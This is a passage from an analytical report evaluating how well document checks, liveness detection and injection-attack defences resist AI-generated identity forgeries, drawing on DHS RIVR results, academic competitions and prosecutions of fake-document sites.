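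The same year, the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky reportedly used generative AI to forge South Korean military identity cards for deceptive emails to defence staff. The forgeries only had to convince the people reading the emails. In a 2025 survey of Indian organisations by Forrester and Experian, 69 per cent considered their identity checks inadequate against AI-generated documents. This figure reflects how worried the organisations were and does not show how many forgeries got through.

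Specialists can still find faults in generated cards. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) examined the output of open-source and commercial image models as a document examiner would. Cards generated from scratch often had garbled text and looked too clean. When the models altered an existing card, they smoothed away background patterns and distorted tiny text, even in areas they were supposed to leave alone. Vinogradov concluded that the models copied a card's general appearance but not the texture that printing and engraving leave behind.

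Vinogradov chose illustrative examples and did not measure how often a forgery would succeed. He also warned that blur, compression or poor lighting can hide the details that reveal a forgery. An onboarding system that accepts bad photographs, perhaps because many honest customers have cheap phones, loses much of this protection. Image models have improved since his study appeared in January.

Das and colleagues also found that image models often garble text when they edit documents in non-Latin scripts. Aadhaar cards carry text in Indian scripts, and Pakistani cards carry Urdu, so such errors may expose some forgeries for now. They're a poor long-term defence, because a better model could remove the fault without forgers changing their methods.

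The same survey includes one of the few direct tests of software on AI-made cards. Das and colleagues tried publicly available detection models on synthesised identity cards that were not in the models' training data. Even the strongest model accepted more than 25 per cent of the forgeries (its APCER) at settings meant to favour security. This fits with Vinogradov's findings, since software can miss a fault that an expert would see if it has not been trained to detect it. Commercial products may do better, because their developers can train them on large private collections of real and forged documents.

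Companies that run image generators can refuse requests for identity cards or mark the images as AI-made. Open-source models, which Vinogradov also tested, run on the user's own computer, so a forger can avoid both safeguards.

### Prosecutions of online fake-document services

Forgers have been able to buy finished pictures of documents from websites instead of using an image generator themselves. The best-documented of these sites is OnlyFake, whose Ukrainian creator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026 to a conspiracy involving fraudulent identity documents. The site generated at least 10,000 fake documents between 2021 and 2024, according to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Customers could order American driving licences and passports, or passports from about 56 other countries.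 They could also choose between what looked like a scan and what looked like a photograph of a card on a table, the kind of picture that remote onboarding asks for.

Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. Das and colleagues put the price of a document at roughly $15, so the prosecutors' minimum of 10,000 documents would have brought in only $150,000. The site may have sold many more, or the cryptocurrency it took in payment may have risen in value. Nazarenko faced up to 15 years in prison, but in June the judge decided that the year he had already spent in custody was enough, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

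Nazarenko's guilty plea establishes that he sold the documents, and it is stronger evidence than the police allegations behind most of the Indian and Pakistani cases. Prosecutors also said the documents let customers get around banks' identity checks, but did not publish how many succeeded. Media reports describe some of the documents passing checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and payment companies, but do not give a success rate.

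It is also unclear how much OnlyFake relied on AI. Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, says the site used AI to produce realistic documents, but the prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention AI. Vinogradov thinks it plausible that the site filled in ready-made templates with ordinary image editing and used AI only for parts such as portraits and signatures. If he is right, OnlyFake is better evidence of weak picture checks than of generative AI's capabilities.

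In August 2025, the FBI and Dutch police took down a second marketplace, which sold counterfeit licences for all 50 American states, and documents from several other countries, for as little as nine dollars each. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Mexico linked it to about $6.4 million in illicit proceeds (*U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents*). Vinogradov found traces of standard image-editing software in the marketplace's sample images. Police seized two physical servers and more than 20 virtual ones, but Biometric Update reported that the service reappeared at another address. The announcement included no arrests, which may help explain the quick return.

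### The US government's test of document checks

The US Department of Homeland Security tested how well commercial products detect forged cards in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Seven companies entered the document part. The department used genuine cards from Maryland and California, and forgeries supplied through the laboratory of its investigations agency, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

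The false acceptance rate is the share of forgeries that a product accepted, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine cards that it rejected. For each rate, the department set a threshold for acceptable performance and a stricter goal. It published the results under numbers instead of company names, but two companies identified themselves, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

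| Product | Genuine cards rejected | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 3.15% (met threshold) | 0.88% (met goal) |
| Incode | 0.6% (met goal) | 13.79% (missed threshold) |
| Number 3 | missed threshold | just under 5.7% (met threshold) |
| Number 4 | over 97% (missed threshold) | over 10% (missed threshold) |
| Other three | one met threshold, two missed it | all missed threshold |

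Only Microblink's product met the thresholds for both kinds of error. The department also measured system errors, which are failures of the software itself. Four products met the goal for these, and only number 3 missed the threshold. The products that failed therefore mostly did so by misjudging the cards rather than by malfunctioning.

Number 4 performed worst. It accepted fewer than 3 per cent of genuine cards but more than 10 per cent of forgeries, so a forged card was over three times as likely to pass as a real one.

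The choice between the two best-known products depends on how a bank weighs accepted forgeries against rejected genuine customers. If a bank received 10,000 applications, 100 of them with a forged card, Incode's product would accept about 14 forgeries and reject about 59 genuine customers at the measured rates. Microblink's would accept about one forgery but reject about 312 genuine customers, who would then need a branch visit or a human reviewer.

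Cheap forgeries make a high false acceptance rate more serious, because a forger can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 13.79 per cent chance of success, a forger who tried five times would have a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.88 per cent, the chance would be about 4 per cent. In practice, attempts at the same company would not be independent, because the company could notice the same face or device returning.

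RIVR tested document checking in general, not the detection of AI-made images. Its forgeries came from a government laboratory, and the same software could find AI-generated pictures easier or harder to catch. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) describes a wider test, with more than 2,000 documents from 24 states between July 2025 and January 2026. The trade press reported two states, and the accounts may cover different parts of the programme. Microblink adds that nearly half the systems did no better than chance. It had a commercial interest in that claim, but system number 4 plainly did worse than chance.

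The department had run an earlier version of the test with 12 products, 1,000 genuine cards and 1,000 fakes, according to Biometric Update. It never released the detailed document results, so outsiders can't tell whether the industry has improved since. Companies in RIVR's face-matching tests did much better.

### Competitions on forged cards

Academic competitions publish more detail and show how performance varies with the type of forgery. In *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card*, Tapia, Nieto and colleagues (2025) tested software on 23,851 images of cards from Chile, Guatemala, Mexico and Panama. The forgeries were physical presentation attacks, such as cards shown on a screen, printed copies and cards with altered portraits. The test excluded injection attacks and images that existed only as files.

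Twenty teams registered and the organisers evaluated 74 models. In the first track, all teams trained their models on the same 12,000 images of artificial cards. In the second, teams could use any data they had, including private collections of real documents. The table gives the share of genuine cards that the software rejected (BPCER) when the organisers set it to let through 10, 5 or 1 per cent of forgeries (APCER).

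| Entrant | BPCER at 10% APCER | BPCER at 5% APCER | BPCER at 1% APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, shared training data | 13.2% | 24.4% | 61.0% |
| Incode, winner with own data | 2.6% | 9.1% | 23.0% |
| Next best outside team, own data | 52.3% | 63.7% | 76.4% |
| Best entrant in 2024 | 46.1% | 65.8% | 90.7% |

Even the best entry would have rejected nearly a quarter of honest customers to stop 99 per cent of forgeries. It was the only outside entry in its track to beat the organisers' models, which had trained on tens of thousands of genuine cards from a private collection. Tapia and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was getting access to enough genuine documents. Privacy law restricts the sharing of real identity cards, which gives companies with millions of customers a large advantage over universities.

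Cards from Panama were the hardest in both tracks, and the shared training data included none. Software sold internationally could have the same trouble with Indian or Pakistani cards if its developer has few examples of them. Some models in the competition took one or two minutes to judge an image, which is too slow for opening an account online.

The organisers added passports in 2026 and attracted more teams, with 63 registered. They rank teams by a weighted average of the three rates in the table, with half the weight on the strictest setting. Lower scores are better. *The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Incode won both tracks, scoring 27.82 per cent on shared data and 68.71 per cent in the open track. The winning scores in 2025 were 40.48 and 14.76 per cent respectively.

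Facephi's *Joint Research Against Document Fraud in Identity Documents* (2026) claims that error rates have fallen in both tracks of the competition since the first edition. Facephi sells identity checks and helped to organise the competition. The open-track score improved between 2024 and 2025 but then became more than four times worse. The most likely reason is a harder test, with more varied attacks and documents, so the scores don't show that detection got worse. The good result in 2025 does seem to have depended heavily on which cards and forgeries the organisers chose.

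### Competitions on AI-made alterations

A forger can also use AI to change part of a genuine card, such as the portrait or birth date, while leaving most of the real printing in the picture. Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues (2025), in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*, tested whether software could detect such changes in injection attacks.

The organisers designed 362 imaginary identity cards in the style of 13 countries, then used generative models to swap faces and replace text. Teams trained their software on 786 genuine images of these cards and 1,572 altered ones. The organisers tested it on further imaginary cards and on 20,000 private images of real documents that no team had seen. They scored each entry from 0 to 1 using F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and gave the real documents 70 per cent of the weight.

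| Team | Imaginary cards | Real documents | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight (Sun Yat-sen University) | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| AG | 0.958 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.765 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.706 |

Only six of the 26 teams beat the baseline, an existing program for detecting altered images. Sunlight scored almost perfectly on imaginary cards but much lower on real ones photographed with hand-held cameras. A bank choosing software by its laboratory score would have picked Sunlight, but UAM-Biometrics did best on the documents that resemble a bank's own.

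The forgeries that were hardest to detect changed one small piece of text, such as a surname or expiry date, using a text generator that the organisers had adapted to real cards. No entry detected these better than chance. The organisers also asked teams to mark which part of a card had changed. For these forgeries, the marks had almost no relation to the real location, so they would not help a human reviewer decide where to look.

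One team, Reagvis, added a test for implausible dates on a card, along with some simple checks of edges and fonts. Its combined score was 0.709, against 0.706 for the baseline. The date test could catch a card with an expiry date before its issue date, but not a birth date changed by two years, because all the dates would still be plausible.

Microblink's *The FREUID Challenge 2026* (2026) describes a newer contest that combines AI-made alterations with physical forgeries on document types that earlier collections neglected. This is closer to the problem facing India and Pakistan. Microblink sells the kind of software the contest tests, so it would help if an independent group repeated the test.

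### Why a register lookup is stronger

A picture of a card is weak evidence because the applicant controls the camera and can resubmit the picture after a failure, and because the software can measure only how closely the picture resembles a genuine document. Generative models are getting better at producing pictures that look genuine.

Vinogradov cites advice from Singapore's financial regulator that banks ask for a short video of the customer tilting the card, which shows whether a hologram changes as it should. A still image would fail this check, but the customer still controls the camera.

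A lookup in the issuer's register avoids this problem because it checks the document's details rather than its image, so a better image model does not help a forger pass it. Biometric Update reported that UIDAI checks documents this way at enrolment, using DigiLocker to connect to the issuers' records.

How much a lookup proves depends on what the issuer compares. The table assumes an accurate register and a forgery that looks convincing.

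| What the forger submits | Picture check | Lookup of details only | Lookup that also compares the applicant's face with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented person | May pass | Fails | Fails |
| A real person's details with someone else's face | May pass | Passes | Fails, unless the matcher makes an error |
| A real person's details with a copy of their face | May pass | Passes | Passes if liveness detection accepts the copy |

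The second row is the main gap. If a bank confirms only that a name, number and birth date belong together, stolen data passes because it is true. In the American marketplace case, the FBI started investigating in 2022 after it discovered a conspiracy to get into cryptocurrency accounts with stolen identity information. Leaks on the scale investigators have described in Pakistan would give forgers many details that a register would confirm.

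Comparing the applicant's face with the photograph on record closes that gap, but liveness detection must then stop a forger who imitates the victim's face, as police allege happened in Ahmedabad. A lookup also repeats any mistake in the register, so the issuer will confirm the identity even if a corrupt operator enrolled a false person or nobody recorded a death.

Even a lookup that checks only the details makes fraud harder to scale, because the forger needs a different real victim for each identity. But many companies cannot use this protection. An issuer may offer no lookup service or refuse access to foreign companies, which leaves the company with only the picture to check.

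## How well does liveness detection work in independent tests?

Liveness detection is the main obstacle for a forger who has a convincing copy of the right person's face. In independent tests, a few commercial products stopped nearly all such copies and rarely rejected genuine customers, but most did badly at one or both of these tasks. The most detailed public tests took place in the United States, so they are only indirect evidence about the software that UIDAI and NADRA use.

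### Passive and active checks

A passive check analyses an ordinary selfie or short video without asking the customer to do anything. The software looks for signs, such as odd textures, colours or reflections, that the camera recorded a picture or an object instead of a living face. An active check asks the customer to blink, turn their head or follow a prompt, or changes the light on their face, and then judges the response. Paravision, which sells a passive product, describes both kinds in *Why DHS RIVTD Matters, and What to Ask Your Liveness Vendor*.

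A passive check is quicker and gives customers fewer chances to make a mistake, but it gives the software less information. In an active check, a genuine customer who misunderstands a prompt can fail even if the software works perfectly.

The US Department of Homeland Security tests passive and active products differently. For passive products, its testers run the software on images they collected in advance. For active products, volunteers go through the whole check live. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a technology test and the second a scenario test. The researchers work for the department and the laboratory that runs its tests. A technology test is cheap and easy to repeat, but it can miss problems that arise when people use a product in realistic conditions. When active products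 reject more genuine people than passive ones, part of the difference may therefore come from the test method.

The labels are also imprecise. Identy.io entered software that requires no gestures in the active part of the latest test, according to the company's *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). It counted as active because volunteers used it live.

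### Attack classes and the two error rates

Paravision (2026) summarises the three classes into which the department's testers sort presentation attacks. Class A covers low-effort attacks, such as a printout or a recording shown on a screen. Class B covers moderate-effort attacks, such as a mask. Class C covers attacks that need specialised equipment or cost more. The classes rank attacker effort, and a product can stop a difficult attack but miss an easy one.

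A single average can therefore hide a serious weakness. ISO (2023), the international standard for this kind of testing, gives the example of two systems that each face ten types of attack. The first detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90 per cent overall. The second detects 85 per cent of each type. The first has the better average but is the worse choice if attackers learn that the tenth type works, because they can then get through every time.

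RIVR, the department's 2025 test, avoids this by publishing each product's APCER, the share of attacks it accepts, for its worst type of attack in its worst class. Incode, which entered both parts of the liveness test, points out that a product that stopped three types completely and missed 13 per cent of a fourth would be listed at 13 per cent. RIVR's figures therefore look worse than the averages in sales material, but they are a better guide to what a determined forger could do.

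An APCER also means little without the BPCER, the share of genuine people a product rejects, because a stricter setting usually lowers the APCER but raises the BPCER. In an extreme case, UNIFESP's fingerprint entry rejected almost every genuine user.

### RIVR's results

The department ran the liveness part of RIVR in 2025, testing six active and 12 passive products with 645 volunteers and three smartphone models. The results came out in 2026. As in the document tests, each measure had a threshold and a stricter goal. The threshold for BPCER was 5 per cent. The table, based on Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, gives the number of products that met each threshold.

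| | Active (6 products) | Passive (12 products) |
|---|---|---|
| Met the BPCER threshold | 2 | 8 |
| Met the APCER threshold | 3 | 1 |
| Met every threshold | 1 | 1 |

Most passive products let genuine people through but also accepted too many attacks. Half of the active products stopped enough attacks, but most rejected too many genuine people.

Several companies have since revealed which code names in the results were theirs, including those with the three strongest results:

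| Product | Type | Genuine people rejected (BPCER) | Attacks accepted (APCER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | under 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Identy.io | Active | about 6% | 0% |

Only Paravision's and Idemia's products met every threshold. Identy.io's was the only one of the 18 to stop every attack, but it missed the BPCER threshold by about one percentage point. The company says its software rejected 3.4 per cent of genuine people on Android phones and about 6 per cent on iPhones, so the published figure reflects the iPhone result.

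The differences between the products are larger in practice than they look as percentages. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them from forgers using the type of attack that works best against its product. At the measured rates, Paravision's software would accept about two forgers and reject about 50 genuine applicants. Idemia's would accept about three forgers and reject about 475 genuine applicants. Identy.io's would stop all 100 forgers and reject about 594 genuine applicants. About two in three of the people Paravision's product rejected would be forgers, compared with about one in seven for Identy.io's. If fraud were rarer than one application in 100, genuine people would make up a larger share of the rejections for all three.

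Accounts differ on how many products met the goal for BPCER, as opposed to the threshold, but three is the better-supported figure. Biometric Update's main report says three did, all of them passive. Paravision also counts itself as one of three, although it had a commercial reason to claim that it was alone. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* calls Paravision the only provider to meet the goal, but probably meant the only one among the companies that had named themselves, which it was discussing.

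Aware entered one active and one passive product, and both failed the security test overall. The active product met the BPCER threshold, stopped every class A and class B attack, and did well on speed and user satisfaction. But Idemia's was the only active product to meet all the thresholds, so Aware's must have failed on class C. Aware's passive product stopped every class C attack but missed the APCER threshold, so it must have failed on the easier classes. A bank worried mainly about cheap attacks in large numbers would therefore do better with the active product.

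Among passive products, Paravision's had the lowest APCER and Incode's, which met the BPCER threshold, had the second lowest. Paravision says the next best product's APCER was eight times its own, which would be about 14 per cent. At that rate, a forger using the method that worked best against Incode's product would have succeeded about once in seven attempts.

Paravision also says its passive product was about ten times as fast as the best active one, taking 2.3 seconds instead of 23. However, the 2.3 seconds includes only the time the software took to process an image, not the time needed to capture it, while the 23 seconds covers the whole transaction, including the time people spent following instructions.

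### Have the products improved since 2024?

In 2024, the department tested six active and 15 passive liveness products in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. About 660 volunteers took part and testers carried out more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Products had to keep both error rates below 3 per cent, a stricter benchmark than in 2025.

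Nine of the 15 passive products met the benchmark for BPCER, the rate at which genuine users are wrongly rejected, but none of the active products did. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reported rates of 3.5 to 58.6 per cent for the active products. They wrongly rejected about 9 per cent of volunteers aged 18 to 45 and 20 per cent of those aged 46 or over, while the median passive product wrongly rejected none.

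Security varied even more. Two active and two passive products stopped every attack, while one product accepted 88 per cent of the attacks that used screens or printouts. The median for those attacks was 2 per cent, so typical performance was reasonable, but a buyer could still have chosen a product that stopped few of them.

Two active products met the BPCER threshold in 2025, whereas none met the 2024 benchmark, but this is weak evidence of progress because the limit rose from 3 to 5 per cent. The limit for accepted attacks was also looser, so Idemia's 3.3 per cent passed in 2025 but would have failed in 2024. Of the 18 products in 2025, only Paravision's would have met both 2024 limits.

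Only Idemia and Paravision have figures for both rounds, and Idemia's results against attacks worsened while Paravision's improved. Idemia's active product stopped every attack in 2024, but in 2025 it accepted 3.3 per cent of the attack type it handled worst. Paravision reported an APCER of 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 1.7 per cent in 2025. Its BPCER rose from 0.3 to just under 0.5 per cent, but with groups of this size that is a difference of about one person. The attacks may also have been harder in the second round, so the results do not show whether the industry is improving overall.

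Both rounds probably understate how often passive products reject genuine people. In 2024, according to Howard and colleagues, the department judged these products only on well-lit images that staff had helped to capture. When Howard and colleagues later tested nine passive products in dim light and with volunteers taking selfies unaided, the products rejected more genuine people.

### Impostors who resemble their victims

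Only the face matcher can stop an impostor who uses their own face. The first part of RIVR tested face matching by comparing the selfies of 1,632 volunteers with the photographs on American identity cards.

Of RIVR's three parts, products did best on matching and worst on document checking. Ten of the 16 matching products met all the thresholds and five met all the goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. To meet the goals, a product had to accept fewer than one impostor in 10,000 and reject fewer than 1 per cent of genuine people. Three products failed to match more than half of genuine people to their own cards. Some products had difficulty cropping and reading the small portrait on the card. A register lookup avoids this step because the register already holds a digital photograph.

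The usual false match rate comes from pairing people at random, but a fraudster would not choose a victim that way. When the testers paired people of similar age, sex and race, the median product's false match rate was about 11 times higher. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* reports that only seven products then had an acceptable rate, and only three met the goal of less than 0.01 per cent. Paravision was the only company to meet all the goals. In the 2024 round, impostors of similar age, sex and race were about ten times as likely to succeed as random ones, so developers have not made much progress on this problem.

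The risk of a false match grows with the number of stolen identities a fraudster tries. Shufti, another of the five companies that met the main goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons between people of similar demographics, a rate of 0.02 per cent. At that rate, a fraudster who tried the stolen identities of 1,000 demographically similar people would have about an 18 per cent chance of matching at least one (1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18). Leaks in India and Pakistan have exposed far more than 1,000 records, and this type of fraud needs no AI. A service can reduce the risk by checking whether the same face appears under several names.

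### What a laboratory pass certificate shows

Most buyers will see a laboratory pass before they see a comparative test. The best-known laboratory is iBeta in Colorado, which tests products against the ISO standard for a fee. It sorts attacks into levels by the skill and expense involved. Level 1 uses simple, readily available methods, and Level 2 allows more specialised ones.

iBeta (2025) shows what a pass covers. The letter is about one version of the face software made by a company called Iris ID, running on the company's own camera unit and connected to a Windows computer. Over ten days in July 2025, testers made 900 Level 1 attacks, 150 of each type, and spent no more than eight hours on any type. None succeeded. The people whose faces they copied cooperated and supplied high-quality photographs and videos, so in that respect the testers had an easier job than most criminals.

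Zero successes in 900 attempts is strong evidence, but the true APCER could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, even if every attempt were independent. For any single type of attack, with only 150 attempts, the limit is about 2 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger because the attempts are not fully independent, since a Level 1 test involves only about ten subjects, according to iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022).

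The letter does not give the BPCER, which iBeta measured and reported to the client. According to Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta*, the laboratory often allows a BPCER of up to 15 per cent, and many vendors do not publish theirs. A product could therefore pass while rejecting about one genuine customer in seven.

Passing iBeta's test also does not make a product ISO-certified. The ISO standard explains how to test and report but sets no pass mark, and iBeta chose its own levels and limits. iBeta says that neither it nor its clients may claim that ISO has certified a product. Some vendors still call a pass a certification, including Incode, which refers to its "iBeta Level 3 certification".

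Several companies have results from both kinds of test, and RIVR was harder for all of them. Identy.io reports no errors in its iBeta tests, but in RIVR it rejected about 6 per cent of genuine people on iPhones. Paravision also reports a perfect score at Level 2, but had small error rates in RIVR. Incode's passive product missed the APCER threshold in RIVR, but the company says it passed the new Level 3 without an error within about two or three months, in early 2026. Incode says it had improved its software in the meantime. That may be true, but the two tests used different attacks and scoring, so the results cannot show how much of the change came from better software.

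Paravision compares a laboratory pass to the safety mark on an electrical appliance, and RIVR to a consumer magazine's review of competing models. The analogy is fair, although Paravision did unusually well in RIVR and benefits if buyers rely on it. Its claim that RIVR is the first test of its kind for liveness detection is less convincing, because NIST (2023) had already published a comparison of passive products and the department's 2024 round compared both passive and active ones.

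A pass mark helps exclude products that fail against basic attacks. A bank choosing among the rest needs to know how often each one accepts an attack and how often it rejects a real person, with all of them tested on the same attacks and on the kinds of phone the bank's customers use.

### How far the tests covered AI-generated video

Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR* reported that the liveness phase would use high-resolution photographs, displays, face masks and other techniques. The 2024 attacks included video played on a screen, according to Biometric Update's *Facephi touts ‘exceptional results’ on RIVTD face liveness detection test*. Neither description mentions AI-generated video, and neither round appears to have measured it separately. Both rounds used physical presentations to a camera and did not test injection attacks. NIST's 2023 comparison also left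 out injected images, according to ID R&D, a vendor that took part.

Results for ordinary recordings probably also apply to AI-generated video in some cases. When a forger plays a video on a screen, a passive check can look for traces of the screen, which appear whether the video is real or generated. A product that reliably recognises screens should therefore stop many AI-generated videos played this way. The attack that police allege in Ahmedabad would probably belong to class A, the lowest under RIVR's definitions, because someone held a moving picture up to the equipment.

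Success at detecting recordings is much weaker evidence that active checks work, because these rely on the customer's response to prompts and a live face swap can follow them. To measure how well active checks work, testers would have to use AI-generated faces that respond to prompts, and publish those results separately.

ISO warns against assuming that error rates for one set of attacks apply to another. Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) tested five research detectors on a type of false face that was missing from the detectors' training data. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to wrongly accept attacks as often as it wrongly rejects genuine people. The average rate ranged from about 2 to 28 per cent, depending on the detector and how the testers presented the false face. The weakest detector's results also varied greatly with the collection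 of images used to train it. Commercial products may do better than these academic programs, but a vendor's good result against familiar attacks does not show that its product will recognise a new one.

iBeta has begun to include AI more directly. It designed Level 3 partly in response to fraud with AI-generated faces, and describes the test as covering photographs, videos, masks and AI-generated faces, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*. The first company to pass was Yoti, which sells identity and age checks. A pass at this level is more relevant to deepfakes than one at Level 1, but it has the same limits as other passes. It does not give a separate error rate for the AI-generated faces or show how the product compares with others.

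### The missing results for Aadhaar and NADRA

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the systems that check the most people. UIDAI's statements about liveness detection include no APCER or BPCER, and neither UIDAI nor NADRA has named itself as an entrant in the American tests. An independent laboratory may have tested either system privately, but without published figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Aadhaar's face check performs more like Paravision's product or like the one that accepted 88 per cent of screen and printout attacks.

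Biometric Update reported that UIDAI refused in 2023 to give MediaNama details of its liveness project, citing a clause of India's Right to Information Act. The clause protects trade secrets and commercial confidence when disclosure would harm a third party's competitive position, but allows disclosure if the authority decides that the wider public interest justifies it. MediaNama had asked only for non-confidential details, and a tender is normally a public document.

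The refusal suggests that UIDAI is unlikely to volunteer test results. It is not evidence that the software works badly, because the request was about a fingerprint project that had only just begun, not Aadhaar's face authentication.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping some results secret. As ISO's example shows, attackers could exploit the news that one type of attack always works, and a national system's results cannot be published under a code name as those of RIVR's entrants were. But the BPCER helps a forger very little, and citizens need it to judge how often the system wrongly rejects them. UIDAI could publish it and state whether independent testers found the APCER below a set limit for each class of attack. This would not identify the attacks that worked or reveal how the software detects them.

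The American results are a poor substitute for such a test, even if an agency used a component from a company that did well. RIVR used an iPhone 14, a Galaxy S22 and a Pixel 7, while Aadhaar face authentication has to work on entry-level phones. In 2024 the department found that error rates for both genuine people and attacks varied significantly with the type of phone. A useful test for India or Pakistan would use the official capture app on the cheap, ageing phones that people there own, with volunteers who resemble the population in age and skin tone. It would also include people who have never taken a selfie for an identity check, because a BPCER measured only on experienced users would be too low.

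## Can a system tell when video did not come from its camera?

A system can sometimes tell, but usually not from the picture alone. In an injection attack the forger replaces what the camera recorded, so the system needs evidence about the phone, the camera or the moment of capture. Two recent studies tested methods that use such evidence. One method could stop 99 per cent of attacks only by rejecting two-thirds of genuine people, and the other accepted about a third of simulated attacks. European and American rules now require defences against injection.

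### Why liveness detection is not enough

The ISO standard for testing liveness detection covers only false samples that someone physically presents to a sensor. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), provides a method for testing defences against injection.

Even if a bank's liveness check never accepted a photograph, a mask, a screen or a generated face as a living person, a forger could still inject a genuine recording of the customer, perhaps from a fake job interview. The check would correctly find that the video shows a living person, but it couldn't show that the person was in front of the phone during the check. Persona's figures showed that this kind of fraud needs no AI.

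Generated video and injection each make up for a weakness in the other. A live face swap can follow prompts that would defeat an injected recording. Injection preserves nearly all of the video's quality and avoids showing the swap on a screen, which the best liveness systems now detect easily, according to *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025). Kévin Carta edited the CEN specification and directs a laboratory that sells this kind of testing.

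Injection is also easier to repeat, because a forger who has found a way to inject video can reuse it remotely, without holding a mask or screen up to a camera each time. ANSSI and BSI's *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, a 2025 paper by the French and German cybersecurity agencies, warns that injection attacks scale with little risk to the attacker.

Liveness detection still has some value against injected video, because the video has to pass that check too. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) makes this point but adds that liveness detection cannot deal with every case.

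### Are the phone and the app genuine?

An identity app relies on the phone's operating system for the camera's pictures. Owners can remove the manufacturer's restrictions on that system (rooting or jailbreaking), and software on a computer can imitate a whole phone. The app can look for signs of either, but a modified phone may hide them.

Device attestation is stronger. A protected part of the phone signs a statement about the condition of the phone and the app, and the bank's server checks the signature. This makes tampering harder to hide, but it does not verify what was in front of the lens, so a forger can still point an unmodified phone at a screen playing a forged video.

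Manufacturers could go further and have the camera sign its pictures. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics think this is possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Many webcams and built-in cameras have no such protection.

### Is the camera real?

A virtual camera is software that a computer or phone treats as a physical camera. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) tried to recognise virtual cameras without analysing the video. They work for Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan that develops identity checks. Their web page sends the camera a series of requests, and a machine learning model uses the responses to classify the camera as physical or virtual.

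They collected 32,812 browser sessions, 30,000 genuine and 2,812 attacks. They trained and adjusted the model on 80 per cent of the sessions and tested it on the rest. The last column of the table applies their error rates to 10,000 sessions that include 100 attacks.

| Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) | Result in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 10 attacks accepted, 1,445 genuine users rejected |
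| 1% | 68.3% | 1 attack accepted, 6,762 genuine users rejected |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | Probably no attacks accepted, 9,078 genuine users rejected |

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues call the false alarm rate low, but even the most lenient setting turned away about one genuine user in seven. They say that training on a larger dataset gave noticeably better results, but they don't publish those results. They recommend using the check at a lenient setting as one layer among several.

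The strictest result is also uncertain. The test set contained only about 560 attacks, and 0.1 per cent of 560 is less than one.

The mix of devices is another reason for caution. Attacks made up 35 per cent of the Windows sessions but 4 per cent of the Android ones, and the Linux sessions included 225 attacks and nine genuine users. Cameras also respond differently on different systems, so the model may partly have learnt to recognise the type of device. If so, it would be less reliable against forgers who use ordinary phones.

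The study shows that checking the camera's name is a poor defence, because the name identified the software in only about a quarter of the attacks. In the others, it was missing or disguised. The study covered only virtual cameras in web browsers, so it doesn't show how well a phone app such as UIDAI's could detect injection by other routes.

### Does the video fit the phone's movement?

People usually raise their phone, hold it steady and lower it again when they take a selfie, and the phone's motion sensors record this. A forger who replaces only the video may leave a movement record that doesn't fit this pattern.

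Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026), in *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, tested this idea at Candour, a Finnish identity company, and the University of Oulu. They recorded 375 genuine selfie sequences from 30 people, all seated and using the same phone model, in a single session. They trained detectors only on genuine sequences and tested them on people left out of the training data.

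The researchers used 35 sequences as stand-ins for real injection attacks, which they did not carry out. In six, a phone lying on a table or standing in a mount recorded a face on another screen. In 11, a handheld phone did the same. The other 18 were genuine selfies in which the researchers had shifted the recorded capture time by 1.5 to 3 seconds. The table shows the two most useful detectors.

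| | Detector that accepted the fewest attacks | Detector that rejected no genuine users |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary phone accepted | 0% | 0% |
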